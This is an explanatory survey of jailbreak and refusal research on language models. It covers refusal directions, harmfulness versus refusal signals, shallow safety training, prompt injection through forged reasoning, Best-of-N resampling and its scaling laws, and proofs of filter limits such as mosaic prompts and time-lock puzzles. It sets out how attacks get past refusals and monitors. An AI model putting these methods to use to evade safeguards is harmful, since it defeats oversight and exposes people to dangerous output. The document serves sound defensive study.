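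Wording can matter even in a simplified bookshop chatbot that represents each message with two coordinates. The first measures how strongly the message asks for a book's ending, and the second measures how much it sounds like an order. Suppose the forbidden messages in the chatbot's training averaged (3, 3) and the permitted ones (1, 1). Subtracting the permitted average from the forbidden one gives the direction r = (2, 2), so a message's position along r depends on the sum of its coordinates. The chatbot refuses any message whose sum is above 4, which is the sum at the midpoint between the two averages.

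| Message | Asks for the ending | Sounds like an order | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the killer. | 3 | 3 | 6 | Refused |
| If one had to name the killer, who would it be? | 3 | 0 | 3 | Answered |
| Tell me how long the last chapter is. | 2 | 3 | 5 | Refused |
| How long is the last chapter? | 2 | 0 | 2 | Answered |

Rewording the command as a conditional doesn't change what is requested, so the message moves straight down and crosses the boundary. When an honest customer phrases a permitted question as an order, the question moves up across the boundary and the chatbot refuses it. A chatbot that refused only messages with a horizontal coordinate above 2 would handle all four correctly. This one learned a diagonal boundary because the forbidden messages in its training data also tended to be orders.

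If real models work similarly, changing a word should affect refusal to the extent that it moves the prompt along r. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested this on harmless prompts that eight models had wrongly refused. The researchers used the refusal direction to help locate one influential word in each prompt, then replaced it with a synonym not associated with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. This is good evidence about wrongful refusals, but it does not show that one synonym would get a dangerous request answered.

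Klerings and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features, to identify a feature connected with the grammatical form of a request. Strengthening it made the model refuse all the harmful requests tested in forms other than commands, compared with an average of 18% for randomly chosen features. Suppressing it, however, got the model to give harmful answers only 8% of the time. A strongly forbidden request could remain above the boundary for refusal even without the contribution from sounding like a command. The 18% refusal rate for random features suggests that many prompts were so close to the boundary that almost any disturbance could push them across.

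### More than one direction

Refusal turned out to depend on more than a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions with gradients instead of relying on averages. In every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cone-shaped regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controlled refusal. Larger Qwen models seemed to support cones with more dimensions.

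These directions could still have reflected a single mechanism, because even directions at right angles can affect each other when later layers mix them. The researchers therefore called two directions independent only if suppressing either one left the strength of the other unchanged in every layer. Several directions nearly met this standard and still influenced refusal, and acting on them together had a larger effect than acting on one. To test whether a prompt alone could affect such a direction, they used GCG to tune strings of characters that weakened one independent direction. These strings jailbroke the model 36% of the time.

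Different rewordings could therefore weaken refusal in different ways, and a monitor that tracks only one direction might miss some of them. But Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions towards the same example answers, so the directions may be less distinct than they appear. The search may also have missed other mechanisms.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) partly reconciles the two accounts. Its researchers calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety and those based on a lack of ability. The directions differed, but pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing bad requests and refusing good ones. The researchers propose that all these refusals share a core set of features, while other features shape the style of each kind. So one direction may predict whether a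 model refuses without describing everything that leads to the refusal.

The original method for extracting refusal directions still works on somewhat newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted them from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and checked that interventions had the expected effect. The paper's main finding is that these models refuse less when they have to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. This also fits the competing-objectives explanation, because the required format doesn't allow an ordinary refusal.

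### Harm without refusal

The averaging method cannot show whether r represents the harmfulness of a request, the decision to refuse it, or a mixture of the two, because models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by examining harmful prompts that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

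They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. At the end of the request, activations for harmful prompts that the model answered resembled those for other harmful prompts, but at the end of the whole prompt they resembled those for harmless prompts that the model answered. Harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. Harmfulness therefore seemed to be readable at the earlier token and refusal at the later one. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated.

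Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse, so the researchers needed a test that would distinguish them. They described a user's request, such as baking a cake, and asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether it could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer about the cake from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". When the request was dangerous, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No".

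The test shows that the directions do different things, but it also suggests that the refusal direction may only promote words associated with refusal. The team agreed this was possible after a reader of its online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer.

If a model has separate signals for harmfulness and refusal, a reworded request could register as harmful and still get an answer. A monitor that reads the harmfulness signal should then catch some attacks that get past refusal. On prompts that used persuasion against Qwen2, such a monitor was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Zhao and colleagues also studied Llama 2 and Llama 3, and found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal strong.

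Other attacks weaken the harmfulness signal itself. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks had a lower signal at the end of the request on most of the models it tested. The drop was large for Vicuna 13B and small for MPT 7B. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three attacks and found that the pattern depends on the style of attack. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, and the results for Qwen 2.5 7B were similar.

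| Attack | What it changes | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Gives the model a character to play | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Has another model rewrite the request | Suppressed | Present |
| CodeAttack | Hides the request in program code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

DAN fits the account in which the model represents a request as harmful but still answers it. PAIR, the closest of the three to rewording, does not. Its successful prompts activated the refusal direction, yet the model answered them, so the strength of the refusal signal before the reply cannot alone determine whether the model refuses. Part of the drop in the harmfulness signal may be accurate, because PAIR rewrites freely and some of its prompts may ask for something less harmful.

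Chua and colleagues then measured both signals, harmfulness and refusal, over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Both had returned to roughly the level of an ordinary harmful reply for DAN and PAIR, and had partly returned for CodeAttack. By then the model had started to comply, and it usually continued.

If the separation between the signals causes the weakness, training a model to activate them together should help. Chua and colleagues trained two models to do this on both the prompt and the reply, and the average success rate across four attacks fell to less than a quarter of its original level on both models. Refusals of harmless requests did not increase. But the training also included examples of refusals, so the improvement may not come entirely from linking the signals. They found the same basic structure in five model families. The paper dates from July 2026, but its two main test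 models were released in 2024.

### Safety training that fades after the first words

The late return of the harmfulness signal matters more because models don't often stop partway through a bad answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found a reason they continue by comparing Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with versions that had not had safety training. They gave each pair the same harmful answers and measured, token by token, how differently the two versions predicted what came next. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards.

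The probability of a harmful reply is the product of two parts:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening).

Training can make the product of the two probabilities tiny by lowering only the first, the chance of the opening words. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot has a 1% chance of opening with "The killer is", and a 95% chance of then giving the right name. It reveals the culprit in about 1% of replies, which looks safe. If a rewording raises the chance of that opening to 60%, the share of spoilers rises to 57%, even though nothing else has changed.

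Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has started to help. People who write training examples rarely write one that begins to help and then refuses halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one. The opening words strongly influence the rest of the reply. When Qi and colleagues made the version of Llama 2 without safety training start its replies with an apology and a refusal, harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%.

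To extend the effect of safety training further into the reply, the team trained Llama 2 on 256 harmful requests. In about half of the training examples, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They then tested the model on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Attack | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply already contains 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
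| Reply already contains 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The model remained nearly as useful on ordinary tasks, winning 49.5% of comparisons with a reference model, down from 51.8%. The large drop for replies that already contain harmful text is unsurprising, because the training examples had the same form. GCG, which optimizes for an agreeable opening, is a more independent test, and deeper training halved its success rate. Shallow training therefore seems to be only part of the problem.

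None of these attacks is a simple rewording, so applying the explanation to wording is an inference. The explanation predicts that a rewording will succeed when it makes the model likely to begin its reply differently. For example, the model might begin with a sentence of history if asked about the past, but with an apology if given a command. A direct test would hold the opening of the reply constant and check whether the effect of the wording disappears.

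Later work supports the idea that safety training can act on more of the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the markers that normally introduce an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. The activations at those markers distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones better as the reply grew longer, so the information needed to stop was available. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly safety training suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of a reply. Averaged over three models, this measure was 9.0 with training in stages and 3.3 with a standard method. The models trained in stages were also more resistant to attacks that supply the start of the reply.

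### Why prompt injection is different

The request in a prompt injection may be harmless in other contexts. Sending a file, for example, is a normal task when the user asks for it, but it is theft when the instruction comes from a web page. The model therefore has to identify the source of each instruction. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's messages, web pages and its own earlier reasoning as one stream of tokens, with special tags marking where each part begins and ends.

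In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on those tags. They placed the same passages of web text inside the tags for the system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool roles. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's activations. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only from the differences the tags made to the activations.

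The team tried the probe on a conversation about gardening, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. In a similar test on four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, they placed users' messages inside the tags for tool results. The messages still scored between 76% and 88% as user text. Style apparently affected the scores much more than the tags did.

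If this confusion causes successful injections, hostile text should work better when it sounds like a trusted role. Ye and colleagues wrote text that imitated a model's own reasoning and added it to harmful requests. The attack succeeded on about 60% of requests on average across six OpenAI models, including GPT-5. When they rephrased the text to keep its argument but remove the style typical of the model's reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%, a larger effect than most rewordings of ordinary requests had. Absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones.

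The team also studied ordinary injections, in which a web page contains a command for an assistant to send away a private file. They kept the command the same and varied the text around it. In 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose with the command's similarity to user text, as measured by the probe, from 2% for the least similar commands to 70% for the most similar. The relationship held after the researchers accounted for the role stated in the surrounding text. This is still weaker evidence of cause than the change of style, because the surrounding texts may also have differed in how familiar they were as attacks.

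Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mainly by recognising attacks they have seen before. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and Wallace and colleagues show that GPT-Red uses forged reasoning. GPT-5.6's high resistance to forged reasoning could therefore mean that it identifies the speaker correctly or that it has learned to reject a familiar attack. Role probes would help distinguish the two, but only OpenAI could apply them to the model.

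### Training models to rank their instructions

The main training remedy is an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of roles that determines whose instructions the model should follow when they conflict. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a training dataset, ranks the system first, followed by the developer, the user and the tools. Each role can narrow the acceptable answers, but a lower one cannot permit what a higher one has ruled out. For example, if the bookshop forbids spoilers and a customer asks for a one-sentence answer, the chatbot should give one sentence without a spoiler. If a web page then contains an instruction to name the killer, the chatbot should ignore that instruction.

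The dataset creates these conflicts with rules that a program can check, such as keeping a PIN secret or writing only in a given format. Other projects vary the training method. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt, then used reinforcement learning to train models to reason about which instruction should take priority. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that a greater variety of simulated conflicts helps.

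An instruction hierarchy works only if the model correctly identifies who gave each instruction. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow a hierarchy, according to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), yet Ye and colleagues found that style overrode the tags in these models, among others. The same paper reviews two benchmarks from 2026 that show hierarchies are an incomplete remedy. In one, with 853 tasks and up to twelve levels of priority, the best of 13 models scored 42.7%. In the other, which tested 37 model variants on 2,336 scenarios, a model's success at putting the system's instructions above the user's did not predict how well it handled conflicts in tool results. A developer who has tested only whether users can override the system prompt therefore knows little about what a hostile web page could do.

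## How success grows with the number of attempts

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so it may refuse a borderline prompt once and answer it the next time. An attacker can exploit this by sending the prompt again. Each try takes little effort, so even a wording that almost never works can be dangerous if the attacker sends it many times.

Suppose every attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

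1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, a tester who makes 20 attempts has a 98% chance of seeing only refusals. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and 5,000 attempts raise that chance to 99%.

### Why the average rises slowly

ASR@N averages this chance over all the requests in a test, and some requests are much harder than others. If p is 0.01 for half the requests and 0.0001 for the other half, the average p is 0.00505, but a test in which every request had that p would give very different results.

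| Attempts per request | ASR@N, half easy and half hard | ASR@N, all at the average p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 32% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 100% |

In the mixed test, nearly all the easy requests succeed within the first few hundred attempts, and further progress depends on the hard ones. After 1,000 attempts, 45% of the requests would still not have succeeded, whereas a tester who knew only the average success rate would expect almost all of them to have done so.

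Real benchmarks contain a whole range of difficulties. Statisticians often describe such a range with a Beta distribution, in which the density of p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only adds N to the second exponent, so the integral has a known solution:

unbroken share = B(a, b + N) ÷ B(a, b) ≈ [Γ(a + b) ÷ Γ(b)] × N^(−a).

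B is the beta function, Γ is the gamma function (which extends factorials to fractions), and the approximation holds for large N. The unbroken share falls as a power law because the requests that remain unbroken after N attempts mostly have p below about 1/N, and the share of all requests with p that low is roughly proportional to (1/N)^a. If a = 0.3, halving the unbroken share takes ten times as many attempts.

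Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that the Beta distribution is only one of the distributions that produce a power law. Under mild conditions, the average chance of surviving across requests follows a power law if and only if the density of p behaves like a power of p near zero. Each request's own chance of surviving still falls exponentially, as in the basic formula, but the very hard requests make the average fall more slowly.

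### Best-of-N Jailbreaking

The founding study of this effect, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024), took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and altered them at random by scrambling characters, changing capitals and adding typing noise. The researchers sent each model up to 10,000 altered versions of every request, stopping when a GPT-4o judge marked an answer as harmful. The program did not use failed attempts to choose later ones. The researchers then read every flagged answer, which matters because Best-of-N is very prone to false alarms. They counted incomplete answers as successes if they contained relevant information.

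Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in the original wording. When given altered versions, it answered 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o answered about half of the requests within 100 attempts per request, which cost $9, and 89% within 10,000. Similar random changes to images and recorded speech also worked.

The results for most models fitted the curve

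−log(ASR@N) = cN^(−b),

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. When ASR@N is close to 1, −log(ASR@N) is almost equal to the unbroken share, so this is the same power law, with b in place of the Beta distribution's a. Llama 3 8B was an exception whose curve fell faster. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack broke every request on that model within the limit, so the model had no group of very hard requests to slow the average.

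Hughes and colleagues also resent each successful prompt 100 times. At temperature 1, where the model samples from its full range of likely tokens, the text prompts worked again only about 30% of the time. The average ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, where the model nearly always picks the likeliest token, prompts tended to either work or fail consistently.

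A successful prompt works only about 30% of the time when reused, so much of the attack's success comes from drawing many samples rather than from finding a wording that works reliably. The alterations also matter, because the original request usually works far less than 30% of the time. In a direct comparison with 500 attempts per request, altered text succeeded on between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as the original wording, depending on the model. The researchers found no pattern in which alterations worked for which requests.

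This makes jailbreaks harder to fix. A developer who tests a reported jailbreak with a 30% success rate five times has a 17% chance of seeing only refusals and dismissing the report. Blocking that exact text would also achieve little, since another random version would soon work.

### Sending the same request again

An attacker can get some harmful answers by repeating the same request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) took 50 harmful requests that Llama 2 7B, an old model, had refused when asked once, and asked it for 100 answers to each. They used the default temperature of a popular program for running open models. A judge that looked for common refusal phrases found at least one success on every request. A stricter judge, Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's criteria, found at least one success on 50% of them, and one researcher who read the answers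 informally estimated about 42%.

The 100% figure includes incoherent answers that counted as successes only because they lacked those phrases. Even the lowest figure, though, is far above the zero from a single test. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of success against the number of attempts, and comparing every attack with an equal number of plain repeats.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often a single test gives an unrepresentative answer. Four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, each answered 876 plain harmful requests 20 times, at four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. Even at temperature 0, it changed for 5% to 12%, because of small differences in the hardware's arithmetic and inconsistency in the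 judge. On Llama 3.1 8B, one test matched the result of repeated tests 92.5% of the time.

These figures overstate the danger somewhat, since a change from refusal to partial help counts as much as a change to full help. On Llama, most of the least stable requests asked for copyrighted text, where the boundary is vague. Requests about self-harm were the most stable.

### Predicting thousands of attempts from a hundred

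Testing every request 10,000 times is expensive, so researchers try to extrapolate. The obvious method estimates each request's p from its own results, but it gives p = 0 to any request that survives the test and so treats it as unbreakable. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a single Beta distribution to the results for all requests. They then extend the rate measured at n attempts to a larger number N:

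1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n ÷ N)^a.

For example, if 100 attempts break 60% of the requests and a is 0.3, then 1,000 attempts should break about 80%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. With 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method. They can also invert the formula to estimate how many attempts a given success rate requires. In one case they predicted that an attacker would need 466 attempts to break 95% of the requests, and the actual number was 484.

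The same experiments show that ranking attacks by their success on a single attempt can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attacker called ADV-LLM beat random text changes on the first attempt but fell behind by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, ADV-LLM had succeeded on 75% of the requests and the random changes on 93%. ADV-LLM is better on easy requests, but it leaves more requests with almost no chance of success.

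Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that fitting a straight line to the early part of the curve, as Hughes and colleagues did, gives poor forecasts from small samples. The power law may appear only at large N, and the points on the line all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated. Kazdan and colleagues also fit a Beta distribution, and use more of their attempts on requests that have not yet succeeded, because those determine the later part of the curve. All these methods assume that p stays fixed from one attempt to the next, so they do not apply to attackers like PAIR that change their prompts after each refusal.

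### Power law, exponential or neither

Researchers disagree about what happens at very large N. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the power law can give way to a much faster, exponential fall:

unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−v) × e^(−mN).

In their theory, m is zero if some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, which leaves only the power law. If every request has at least some minimum chance of failing, m is positive and the exponential eventually dominates. With a minimum p of 0.01, at most 0.004% of requests would remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts. Halder and colleagues found that the share of unbroken requests fell exponentially when they added GCG's strings to requests for weaker models such as Llama 3.2 3B. Results for a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to the power law even under attack.

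In *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026), Biroli argues that neither description is right. He borrows a "trap model" from the physics of glass, in which a system escapes from a valley by random jumps over a barrier. The valley represents safe behaviour, and each request has its own barrier height. If the heights follow a bell curve, extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law requires, so the exponent keeps rising with N. In Biroli's data, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

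Biroli attributes the exponential regime to small datasets. Once the attacker has broken every request except the hardest, the curve follows that request's (1 − p)^N, which is exponential. To test this, Biroli recalculated the curve for random subsets of the 400 requests. The curves for larger subsets departed from the model's prediction after more attempts, which is consistent with this explanation.

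The trap model also forecast better than a Beta distribution. Fitted on up to 100 altered prompts per request, it predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 prompts to within a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models, while the Beta distribution was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. But the five language models tested were small, and most experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing the text. A blind human check on one model also agreed with only 14% of the main judge's flags, although the trap model still forecast best when Biroli used stricter labels.

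Biroli's explanation is convincing for tests with a few hundred requests, but it does not rule out a real minimum chance of failure when a strong attack is used on a weak model. A judge's false alarms could also make such a minimum appear. If a judge mistakes one refusal in 1,000 for a success, no request can have a measured p below about 0.001, and the curve must eventually become exponential whatever the model does. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* describes another possible curve, which levels off as the attacker's computing power grows, but computing power is a different measure from the number of attempts.

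To settle the question, researchers would need thousands of distinct requests, each tried at least 10,000 times with the same attack, and a judge whose false-alarm rate they had measured on refusals. If the exponential regime kept starting at larger N as they added requests, it would be an effect of dataset size, but if its starting point stopped moving, there would be a real minimum. Before that point, a constant exponent would support the power law, and a rising exponent would support the trap model. With 10,000 requests, this would take 100 million attempts per model, which is feasible for a small open model and expensive for a leading one.

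### Forecasting rare failures

A company with millions of users also has to worry about prompts it has never seen, one of which may be far more effective than anything in its tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how effective the best prompt in a large deployment will be. They use extreme-value statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs such as floods. The method has four steps:

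1. Draw several hundred prompts from one source and estimate each prompt's probability p of producing the forbidden answer.
2. Keep the ten highest values.
3. Convert each to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of how rare such prompts are.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts.

Suppose the best prompt in 100 has a p of 0.0001 and the best in 1,000 has a p of 0.001. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by 0.75. The best prompt in 10,000 should have a p of about 0.006, and the best in 100,000 about 0.02. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably have found no successful prompts.

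Jones and colleagues tested this method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both without safety training, using prompts about 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

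Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

The forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they don't. Other experiments suggest that the error could be large. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 random alterations per request to reach a 74% success rate, but only 274 when they put a long series of example conversations in front of each request. A forecast based on the first attack would have greatly underestimated the success rate of the second.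 An attacker that learns from refusals, as GPT-Red does, also breaks the assumption.

### Rate limits and account monitoring

Limiting the number of attempts protects hard requests much better than easy ones. In the half-easy, half-hard example, a cap of 100 attempts instead of 10,000 lowers the attack success rate from 63% to 1% on hard requests, but only from 100% to 63% on easy ones. Caps would have to be low to stop Best-of-N. On the Claude and GPT models, between 53% and 71% of the requests that eventually succeeded did so within the first 100 attempts.

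Closing accounts after suspicious failures can do more. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of getting the attacker's account closed. The chance that the attacker succeeds first is

p ÷ (p + d − pd).

With p = 0.001 and d = 0.01, this is 9% even if the service sets no limit on attempts, whereas without monitoring the attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. Opening ten accounts one after another raises the attacker's chance to 61%, so the service also has to make new accounts hard to get or recognise the same attack coming from several of them. Best-of-N should be easy to recognise, because it sends hundreds of scrambled copies of one request. An attacker who rewrites the request fluently each time would be harder to spot. Honest users could also look suspicious if the model keeps refusing their harmless questions.

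Per-account measures also don't protect against many people who each try once. If a million people each send a different prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of working, the chance that at least one gets a harmful answer is 63%, even though no account has done anything unusual. A service has to look at its traffic as a whole to address this risk. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest p among the prompts users actually send and updating the forecast as it rises, which would also help keep the forecast accurate when attackers change their methods.

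## Proofs about what filters can and cannot guarantee

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that a claim that a filter is safe covers every possible input and every step the system might take. A tester can therefore refute the claim but can never finish checking it. A proof can cover all those inputs at once if its assumptions hold. Researchers have proved several limits on what filters can do and a few things that filters can guarantee. They disagree mostly about how well the proofs' assumptions fit real systems.

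### Judging text by its meaning

A filter can perfectly enforce a ban on a fixed list of phrases by checking every message against the list. Rules about what a text means or does are harder to enforce. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider a filter that must block every program that behaves in a forbidden way, such as malware, and allow all others. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can do this.

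No filter can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it will do harm. Take any calculation and write a program that first carries it out and then deletes the user's files. The program does harm only if the calculation eventually finishes. A perfect filter could therefore determine whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) generalises the result. If a model can output any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts the rule forbids. If no algorithm can, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that catches everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

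A filter that makes infinitely many errors can still make them rarely in practice. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of ordinary use, some filter catches everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything permitted. This filter allows only a long list of common, permitted texts, and someone would have to know which texts belong on it. Real models also have a maximum output length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs and a perfect filter exists in principle. However, no general method can construct one for every length.

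Glukhov and colleagues' second argument does apply to outputs of limited length. Suppose a model can put its answer into any code the user describes. A reply that looks like a recipe for bread could then encode a forbidden text. If the filter sees only the reply, and must block anything the user could decode into something forbidden, it has to block everything. This assumes that the model can apply any code without mistakes and that the filter doesn't know which codes the user can undo. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not cover filters that also read the prompt, where the user may have had to explain the code.

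Simple rules can work well despite these limits. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that searched each reply for a fixed set of secret values. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. But a search for exact values would miss a secret that had been encoded.

### Permitted pieces of a forbidden whole

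A user can also assemble something forbidden from permitted answers, even if no single answer reveals it. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot won't name the killer but will answer yes-or-no questions about the killer's name. If a novel has 20 suspects, five questions are enough to identify the killer, because each answer can halve the list and five answers can distinguish up to 2^5 = 32 suspects.

An attacker can split a forbidden request into pieces that each look harmless and then combine the answers, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. For example, an attacker could build malware from functions that each have ordinary uses, requesting each one in a separate conversation. In the extreme case, an attacker can extract a whole forbidden text one bit at a time through a filter that permits only two different replies. This requires the model to follow the instructions exactly and the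 filter to allow the requests themselves. The attacker also needs to know how the pieces fit together, so the method doesn't help someone who would need the finished text to know what to ask for. A filter that checks each message separately can't reliably stop such an attack, however accurate it is.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

Safety training often makes bad behaviour unlikely without making it impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can make such behaviour likely again. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text,

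P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad source before any prompt. A prompt s shifts the weights towards whichever source was more likely to have written it. The odds that the next sentence comes from the bad source become

[α ÷ (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) ÷ P₊(s)].

Suppose α is one in a million, and the bad source is ten times as likely as the good one to write each sentence of the prompt. After six sentences the odds are even, and after eight they are 100 to 1 in favour of the bad source. If further training made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only three more sentences. In general, the theorem guarantees that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

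(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

Here β measures how strongly each sentence favours the bad source on average, and ε is the permitted gap between the model's behaviour and a chosen level of bad behaviour. Generating n replies and choosing the best doesn't help much, because the guaranteed length grows by only (log n)/β, which is a little over one sentence for sixteen replies in this example.

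The mixture assumes little, because any model can be written as a combination of two parts. The stronger assumptions are that one part behaves badly after every possible prompt, and that the two parts remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. Some models may have no part that always behaves badly. Suppose that after every harmful sentence, a model has at least a 10% chance of returning to its usual refusals. The probability of an unbroken run of harmful sentences then shrinks towards zero, so no fixed share of the model is permanently bad. Such a model could still do a lot of harm, but the theorem would not apply to it. Training a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer, as Qi and colleagues did, might therefore make the first assumption less likely to hold.

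Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B. Nobody knows how to extract a model's bad part, so they used a copy they had trained to make disagreeable statements. A few sentences written by the copy were enough to make the original model behave similarly, roughly as the theory predicted, and a system prompt encouraging good behaviour delayed the change by about one sentence. The result supports the proposed mechanism in an old model, but it doesn't support the assumption that a permanently bad part exists. The theorem also covers only the model, so a separate classifier might still flag several sentences of hostile text.

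### Filters weaker than the model

A filter that reads every message has to use little compute, so it is usually much smaller than the model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this difference can make the filter fail. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model, that innocent prompts are highly varied, and that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a problem that someone can create quickly but nobody else can solve without a set amount of computation. Cryptographers have plausible candidates but no proof that any of them is secure.

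An attacker can lock a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hide the puzzle in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model can run long enough to solve the puzzle and recover the request, but the filter cannot. A filter that could distinguish these prompts from innocent ones would extract information about the puzzle faster than the assumption allows. So a filter that accepts nearly all innocent prompts must also accept nearly all of these hostile ones.

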